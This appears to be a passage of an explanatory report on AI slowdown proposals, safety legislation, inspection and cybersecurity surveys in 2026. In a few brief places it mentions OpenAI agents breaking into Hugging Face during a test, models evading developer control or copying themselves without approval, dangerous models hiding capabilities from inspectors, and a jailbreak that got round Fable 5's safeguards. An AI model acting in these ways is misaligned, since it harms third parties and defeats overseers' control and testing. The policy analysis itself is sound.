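The only thing Amodei committed Anthropic to do on its own was let outside evaluators inspect it. Evaluators could help prove that a company had slowed down, but they would not slow it. The limits on speed come in the second step, which depends on other companies agreeing, so the essay does not commit Anthropic to slowing down immediately.

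He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that current models do have failures worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to people who wanted the 2023 pause for technical research, but a weaker one to those who wanted time to build institutions. The governance tools that Amodei and his colleagues found missing in 2026 would have been useful regardless of what the 2023 models could do.

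### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Both appeals rest on the collective action problem that Scher and colleagues also described. Axios compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two equal firms, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

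| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B slows, firm A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so both race and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if both slowed. A promise to slow down does not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

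An authority can change this by punishing firms that race. Suppose it detects racing with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*, measured in the same units as the table. Racing then costs an average of *qF*. When the other firm slows, slowing is the better choice if

3 > 4 − *qF*,

and when the other firm races, it is the better choice if

1 > 2 − *qF*.

Both conditions reduce to *qF* > 1. If the authority catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed 2. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, and if it catches none, no fine is large enough.

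This makes the signers' request more precise. Technical tools such as chip monitoring, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, would raise *q*. Governance tools would supply *F*, which might be a fine, a lost licence or a trade sanction, and both kinds of tool are needed. If the authority also has a probability *r* of wrongly punishing a firm that has slowed, the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* > 1. An inspector who cannot tell ordinary research from forbidden research would therefore give firms little reason to comply, however heavy the penalty.

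The illustration leaves out several things that could make cooperation easier. One is that real companies meet repeatedly, so each can threaten to race in future if the other races now. Suppose a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, and both race forever after either one races. Slowing throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while racing immediately is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Slowing is at least as good once *d* reaches one half, even without a fine. But each company must be able to tell whether the other has raced, and the threat fails if automated research gives the winner a permanent lead.

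The table also leaves out any danger to the winner of the race. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that danger lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.5, a firm that knows its rival is slowing will prefer to slow too. It would still race if its rival raced, since racing would give it 2 and slowing only 1. Reliable monitoring might then be enough, because firms would need assurance that their rivals were slowing more than they would need penalties for racing.

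Amodei has long argued that competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. If caution brings a firm an extra benefit *b* in staff and customers, slowing becomes the better choice when *b* + *qF* > 1. Amodei considers the effect very strong, but evidently not sufficient by itself, since he also thinks the industry needs government help to slow down.

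OpenAI's pauses are a reason to doubt the simplest version of the argument. The company stopped some of its most important work at least twice without waiting for its rivals. The pauses were short and partial, and they followed failures of its own systems, so they are not evidence that a company could withstand falling behind for a year. But they show that a company's losses from slowing alone depend on how long it slows, which a table with only two choices cannot represent.

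The table also omits facts that make cooperation harder. There are more than two companies, they are not equal, and some are in China, where a US regulator cannot fine them. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination among American laboratories might be straightforward and considered an arms race with China a much larger threat. The table includes only the companies' gains, but a slowdown could benefit the companies and harm the public, or the reverse.

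### Too weak, or deliberately vague

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the statement better than nothing but far from candid. In a clause-by-clause commentary that Mowshowitz reprints, he compares the opening to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commutes while disagreeing about whether it has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, a dispute that would lead any authority to close it.

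Soares also objects that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or machines replacing humanity. He suspects that readers will think of the milder meaning while many signers mean the more serious one. He doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence, and he calls "pace" a weasel word. In his version, society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

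Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is too soft and prefers Soares's sentence to the original. But he defends the signers' choice because he believes "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He thinks the letter could not have said more without losing some important signers, or attracted more of them without saying less. He answers the complaint about security measures by saying they are necessary, even if not sufficient.

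The signers' comments give some support to Mowshowitz's defence of the vague wording. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for example, signed while declaring opposition to stopping. But nobody tested a stronger draft, so how many signatures it would have lost is unknown. Even if he is right, people with very different fears could sign the same sentence, so a government cannot tell from the list how many signers would support it if it ordered a slowdown.

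One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would matter. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own management, whereas this one was aimed at a US government that dislikes giving international bodies control over military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that policymakers find such letters very useful. Politicians know they are not experts, this reader said, and a credible public warning makes it easier for them to justify acting.

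### Whether the companies are serving themselves

A more cynical explanation is that AI companies want rules that protect their position. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to supervise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

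Critics can cite Amodei's own arguments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead. Whether a slowdown would protect that lead depends on its design. A rule that let every company improve by the same amount each year would keep the leader in front, while a fixed ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. Anthropic's support for a ceiling would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than its support for equal yearly improvement.

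Coxon's resignation is some evidence against the idea that employees exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. He left two months before he would have gained ownership of his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". At least one signer therefore held to his warning at considerable personal cost. But his case is not evidence of the motives of more than a thousand others, most of whom kept their jobs, and Coxon himself had concluded that Anthropic was not acting responsibly.

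Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that employees of such bitter rivals agreed. Their agreement makes it less likely that the statement was a plan to benefit one company, but it could still have been a plan to benefit all of them at the expense of newcomers or customers. Some signers shared this worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, while Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

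The companies' motives matter less if someone else has the power to impose a slowdown. A company might support outside evaluators because it expects to pass their tests more easily than its rivals, but the evaluators could still discover something dangerous. Suspicion about motives is a stronger objection to any plan in which companies choose their own evaluators, agree on their own limits and decide when those limits no longer apply.

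### The obstacle of antitrust law

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements raise prices. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models could closely resemble one of these, even if the companies made it for safety. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Chan of Google both mentioned antitrust among the difficulties when they signed. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

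This puts companies in an awkward position when politicians ask them to cooperate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged the frontier laboratories to coordinate the pace of development. They thought coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but their letter could not protect a company from a federal antitrust case.

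AI companies have asked for an exemption that would let them make deals the law normally forbids. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this a "ruse". They support some cooperation, and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead, but disagree that companies need the exemption. Sharing reports of dangerous failures restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates does, so a narrow exemption might cover the safety work without allowing companies to divide up the market. If a regulator set the pace itself, the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

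### What the companies have done since

On September 29 the White House announced an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as participants, and reports that the government was considering making the commitments legally binding. Audits could help outsiders verify a slowdown, but none of these measures limits the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

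After the September pause, OpenAI began training frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system lets OpenAI carry out a pause faster, but the company still decides whether to use it.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be developed safely. He still wanted to slow down, and proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards these principles, but it cannot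 impose a speed limit on its competitors. That would require a law and a regulator with enough access to AI companies to detect violations.

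## The call for binding rules and outside inspection

Many practitioners want enforceable rules for AI companies whether or not development slows down. They argue that the companies cannot credibly assess their own safety because they have financial reasons to avoid oversight and know things about their models that outsiders do not.

### Why practitioners distrust self-assessment

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this case in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the dangers are, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signers did not expect every company to share it voluntarily, because companies have "strong financial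 incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also doubted that special forms of corporate governance would change those incentives. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, which had one such arrangement, a non-profit board that controlled the company.

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides when to stop testing and picks which results to publish. Even honest staff may make those choices in the model's favor when a launch is due.

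The risk of losing customers gives a company a reason to prevent faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes their files. This is one reply to calls for binding rules, but it is much weaker when the danger falls on people who never bought the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, for example, and nobody could have avoided that harm by choosing another supplier.

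### Protection for staff who report dangers

The 2024 signers addressed the companies, not lawmakers, and asked for four promises. A company that accepted them would:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of its handling of risks, and stop punishing critics by withholding financial benefits they have already earned;
- give staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
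- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept, because a laboratory cannot easily do research if its employees may publish its secrets. The signers therefore said that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, and should never release more confidential information than necessary. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should let people deal with a concern without having to trust the company to handle it properly.

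The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. For example, an engineer who discovers that a model could help someone design a pathogen may not have found a violation of any law. Binding safety rules would partly solve this problem if they required companies to report such dangers, because concealing them would then be illegal.

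Of the five signers who still worked at an AI company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name, which is some evidence that the fear of retaliation was real. Thirteen people cannot represent a profession, even with endorsements from Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but they could speak firsthand about the contracts they had signed, which outside researchers answering a survey could not.

### Emergency plans and red lines

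In September 2024, scientists from China and several Western countries published a joint statement after meeting in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. The signers included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist. They warned that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for everyone, and that nobody had yet developed the science needed to prevent it.

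The scientists wanted each country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI emergencies, and an international body where these authorities would agree on minimum preparations. A company would have to register its models, disclose information about them and accept tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Before releasing a model, it would also have to let outside auditors examine its staff, systems and records. For the most worrying models, the scientists suggested that governments could require independent experts to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, before the company trained the model further or released it.

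The Venice statement also asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines, limits that no AI system may cross under any circumstances. A year later, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also many politicians and Nobel laureates from other fields. The call left the choice of lines to governments, but its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without human approval.

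A company could obey a ban on mass surveillance by turning down surveillance contracts. To obey a ban on models that copy themselves, it would have to test whether its models could and would do so, then convince someone else that the tests were good enough. Enforcing a red line on a model's behaviour therefore depends on good inspection.

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the United States has rejected international governance of AI.

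### Audits and approval before release

The main drawback of an audit for a company is the loss of privacy, because it must give outsiders access to its records and unreleased models. The company can also lose months of sales while it waits for approval.

Amodei's proposal to admit outside evaluators is a strong form of audit. In September 2026 a coalition went further in a letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It called for mandatory, independent audits and binding government safety standards, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Most of the signatories were consumer or campaign groups, not practitioners, although FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, also signed.

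The US government already approves some releases without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman described as "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Under this arrangement, a company has to wait for permission without knowing what standard it must meet. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal could be stricter and still fairer to the company.

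### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

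The table sets these and some related measures beside what practitioners requested. None of the federal bills is law.

| Practitioners' demand | Closest US provision | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Whistleblower protection in a June draft, which the July FRONTIER Act left out | No federal AI law; California's SB 53 protects some safety staff |
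| Emergency preparedness | Emergency orders against dangerous models; a duty to be able to shut systems down | Proposed in several bills |
| An international safety body | None in the three main proposals | No agreement |
| Red lines | Limits on the growth of capabilities, and required human oversight, in the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Independent audits | Private verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR; government evaluators in SAFE | Proposed; the White House has told developers to hire auditors by December 31 |
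| Approval before release | A licence in MONITOR; government standards and a power to block release in SAFE | Proposed; the administration already clears some releases informally |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to meet practitioners' demands. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, so the tests would cover models that companies use for automated research but do not sell. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which makes SAFE the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development.

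The bill's weakness is its timing. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until mid-2028. In September 2026, Amodei warned about agents that might exist within 6 to 12 months, well before those rules would apply.

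*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text that Trahan's office published in July, reflects a worry about losing control of AI in its legal definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covered a model evading the control of its developer or user, a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These risks are close to some of the behaviour that practitioners want to forbid. But the definition excluded lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not have stopped the military from using AI in ways that a red line might prohibit.

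*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the same office, describes the July bill's emergency procedure. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a rapid hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, so one lasting 30 days could cost $300 million. Wilful violations would also be crimes. A company earning more than $10 million a day from a new model might accept the fine, so the criminal penalty could deter it more.

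This procedure was to be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophe. It would have limited the government as well as the companies, because officials would have had to defend any such decision.

A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a release from Ted Lieu's office. That would not help with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or with a model that had copied itself elsewhere. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect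 his bill, or rival bills from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, to advance.

#### Where legislators departed from the requests

AI company employees' most concrete request in 2024 was protection for whistleblowers, but lawmakers dropped it as the legislation moved forward. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, had included it in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this bill omits the whistleblower protections. ARI's coalition also left whistleblower protection out of its minimum requirements, listing it among other measures that deserved attention.

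Legislators also spent months debating whether a federal law should override state laws, a question the practitioners' statements hardly mention. Charlie Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a September Senate draft included a similar override, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement of the SAFE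 AI Act, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could have covered an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

All of these bills will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The December proposals are mainly useful as starting points for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

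### Whether inspectors could check the companies' claims

To enforce a standard, an inspector must be able to tell when a company has failed to meet it. The companies employ many of the people best able to do that, pay them far more than the government can, and know their own models better than any outside inspector. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined a blueprint that would require assessments before release. It concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

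The July FRONTIER Act was open to this criticism. It relied on a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to write regulations and receive the companies' reports, with some duties due within 180 days. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, the bill created this position in a single line of its definitions.

One answer is to pay for expertise. In *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Trahan's office said the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which was receiving $15 million at the time, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If CAISI spent the whole amount inspecting about five frontier developers, it would have about $20 million for each. That would pay for a serious team, but Congress must still appropriate the money each year.

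Supporters of private verifiers think a market can supply the skill. In a collection of endorsements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argued for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Accountability would be difficult to achieve, because if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one, as happened with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few frontier developers, relying on government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. This favours SAFE's approach over FRONTIER's and MONITOR's, provided that CAISI can hire people with the skill.

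Inspectors do not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous. If a company approves everything it builds, its approval tells outsiders nothing, and the chance that an approved model is dangerous is still 10%. Now suppose an inspector passes every safe model but catches a share *s* of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

0.1(1 − *s*) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *s*)).

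An inspector who catches half of the dangerous models reduces the chance to about 5.3%, and one who catches nine in ten reduces it to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a mediocre inspector can be better than none. The benefit disappears if people treat a pass as proof of safety and give the model more freedom than they would have given an untested one. It also disappears if the most dangerous models are the best at hiding what they can do, because inspectors would then be least likely to catch them.

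Requiring the company to show that its system is safe would make the inspectors' task easier. They would need to know as much as the developers to find the danger themselves, but when judging a safety case they can refuse permission because a test is missing or an argument has a gap. Liability requires even less foresight, since a court can examine the damage afterward, but it offers no remedy for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

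### Whether heavy rules would protect the largest firms

Audits, reports and legal advice cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so heavy rules can help the large companies they are meant to restrain. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. Some employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* feared this outcome, even though their own employers might have gained from it.

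Legislators have mostly responded by exempting smaller developers. Duties under the July FRONTIER Act would vary with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), by the news service Ripon Advance. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft used a simpler test, counting a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the California and New York laws applied a revenue test only to their category of large developers.

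A revenue threshold protects start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very powerful model, yet escape the June draft's rules because it sold nothing. A threshold based on computing power or tested capabilities would cover that laboratory and still exempt a small company that builds products on someone else's model.

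Thresholds do less to solve the problem of delay. If a new company has to wait six months for an overworked regulator to approve its first model, it may run out of money, while an established rival still has income from its previous model. A licensing system without the budget for enough inspectors could therefore hurt competition as well as safety.

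## What cybersecurity professionals ask for

The best-known requests from cybersecurity professionals are about existing AI systems, not superintelligence. In surveys, about half or more of security staff have wanted to pause adoption of AI tools so that their defences could catch up. But in June 2026, more than 100 security leaders asked the US government to restore access to two of the most capable models available.

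### The wish for a deployment pause

The evidence for the first request comes mainly from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. In early 2025, Emerald Research surveyed 450 security practitioners, managers and senior executives for Cobalt. Of these, 48% wanted a "strategic pause", and 36% said that demand for generative AI had outpaced their team's ability to manage its security. Attacks related to generative AI were the most commonly chosen risk, with 72% counting them among their top IT risks. A third did not regularly test the security of their products built on language models.

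These respondents chose a pause to "recalibrate and reinforce defenses against genAI-driven threats", but the option does not seem to have specified how long the pause would last or who would have to observe it. Cobalt interprets it as a pause in deployment. An organisation that stops adopting AI tools does not stop criminals from using them, though, so some respondents who feared AI-assisted attacks may have wanted a much broader pause than one inside their own company.

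Among senior leaders, 50% wanted a pause, compared with 45% of practitioners and managers. That gap means little, because the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size would be about nine points even if Emerald had chosen respondents at random.

Most people in both groups (68% of leaders and 75% of practitioners and managers) also saw generative AI mainly as a help to security rather than a threat. Since 50% of leaders wanted a pause, at least 18% of all leaders must have held both views. The minimum among practitioners and managers is 20%, so many of those who wanted a pause were not hostile to AI.

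### Why security teams want more time

A security team normally checks a new system before the company connects it to anything valuable, but with generative AI, the team may only find out about the system afterwards. For example, an employee might paste a customer's contract into a chatbot to get a summary, or a product team might connect a language model to the company's database because a competitor has done so. Cobalt blames pressure to launch products quickly, which leaves security staff little time to act.

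Most of the respondents' worries were about data. When asked what concerned their company most, 46% chose the disclosure of sensitive information, 42% the theft or corruption of a model's data, 40% inaccurate data, and 37% leaks of training data.

Cobalt's own tests suggest that these teams have real problems to fix. It rated 32% of the flaws it found in systems built on language models as serious, a higher share than for any other kind of system it tested. Cobalt (2025) reports that customers had fixed only 21% of these serious flaws, compared with 69% of serious flaws across all its tests. According to ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption*, so few are fixed because many organisations lack staff who can assess such flaws and depend on outside suppliers to repair any in the model itself.

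A pause would help companies fix some of these security flaws. The most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests was a long-known weakness in web applications, which a company with a few spare months could fix by itself. It can't fix flaws in a model that someone else built, so its pause would help with those only if the supplier used the time to repair them.

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, said a pause was not realistic because generative AI is so useful to businesses, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He added that "threat actors aren't waiting around". He may be right on both counts, but this position also suits Cobalt best. Customers who worry about untested AI systems hire the company to test them, and it would lose business if they stopped building such systems.

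### Surveys of security staff in 2026

Support for a pause was higher a year later. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, published in April 2026, 61% of 450 security professionals wanted one. The share confident they could keep up with AI's security implications fell from 64% to 51%.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes the two surveys as comparative. A rise of 13 points would be about twice the margin of error for two random samples of 450, but Cobalt does not describe either sample as random. The wording may also have changed. Cobalt counted people who believed a pause was "needed" in its 2025 report and people who "would like" one in its 2026 announcement, and someone can want a pause without thinking it necessary.

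The announcement again calls the wish unrealistic, because 97% of respondents said they were adding AI to their software and services. One in five organisations reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 37% were unsure or preferred not to answer, so the true share could be between 20% and 57%.

Two larger surveys asked about AI at work more generally. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Jones, 2026) reports on one commissioned by Proofpoint, a security software company. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (Darktrace, 2026) presents the other. Darktrace sells security software that uses AI, so it has an interest in finding that AI is both a danger and the remedy.

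| Survey | Sponsor's business | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, 2025 | Penetration tests | 450 security staff and leaders | 48% wanted a strategic pause |
| Cobalt, 2026 | Penetration tests | 450 security professionals | 61% wanted a strategic pause |
| Proofpoint, 2026 (Jones) | Security software | 1,600 CISOs | 85% called the safe use of AI tools a top priority; about 80% had to manage AI risks without a matching increase in resources |
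| Darktrace, 2026 | AI-based security software | Over 1,500 security leaders and staff | 92% were concerned about AI agents at work; 96% said AI could make their own work much faster |

The Proofpoint result suggests that some of those who told Cobalt they wanted a pause might have been satisfied with a larger budget. A team can catch up if the company adopts AI more slowly, but also if it hires more security staff.

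### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos, the model that had learned to find and exploit hidden software flaws, only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The programme grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). On June 9, 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public. SC Media reported that it had the same capabilities as the Mythos models, with safeguards to prevent their misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, a more powerful version of the restricted model, that day.

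Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to ensure it complied. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

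#### The government's case

The order cited national security but gave no details, so much of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5 ignore its safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration. It reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

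There is a reasonable argument for acting before investigating. If a model available to hundreds of millions of people could help attackers cause widespread damage, and someone has already found a way around its safeguards, each day of delay adds to the risk. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that broadly unlocks a model's abilities.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable 5 had identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

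#### What the security leaders asked for

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the security company Corridor, organised an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, published on June 14. It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order.

The signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, as having comparable abilities. They described what the jailbreak had allowed as secure code review, which defenders do every day. They also believed that the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind American ones and that the Chinese government probably had stronger models in private. The order would therefore take the best tools away from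 defenders while attackers kept theirs. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* says the signers considered this unilateral disarmament.

They also asked that any future government restrictions on AI be based on scientific evidence, come from a democratic process, be enforced fairly and openly, and go no further than public safety requires. According to iTnews, the signers disagreed about whether AI should be regulated at all, but agreed on these conditions for any controls.

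Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, provided the most direct evidence for their technical claim. Anthropic had shown her the research behind the order, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She concluded that the requests in it were defensive, and that a developer could not remove a model's ability to answer them without making it worse at repairing software. But Anthropic had asked for her assessment and she signed the letter, so an independent reviewer would have been more persuasive.

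#### Whether the argument holds

The letter depends on a claim that defenders lose more from the restriction than attackers do. Let *a* be the number of extra flaws that attackers could find with the restricted model instead of their next-best tool, and let *d* be the same number for defenders. The safeguards fail to block a share *s* of the attackers' gain. If each flaw that an attacker finds causes harm *h*, and each flaw that a defender finds prevents harm *b*, the restriction reduces total harm only if

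*s* × *a* × *h* > *d* × *b*.

The signers were in effect arguing that *s* and *a* were small, because Fable 5 had strict safeguards and attackers had good alternatives. But if defenders can use the same alternatives, *d* is also small, and the restriction does them little harm. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, told readers that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He also noted that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos, because Project Glasswing was exclusive.

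The best reply is that defenders have fewer alternatives than attackers. A bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, a restriction that criminals don't face. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy" while attackers are not. This would make *d* larger than *a*, although measuring the difference would require tests.

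Stamos also told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", a concern that did not depend on how good Fable 5 was. If developers feared punishment for any model that can find flaws, they might remove this ability from all their models, leaving defenders with no American alternatives.

#### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

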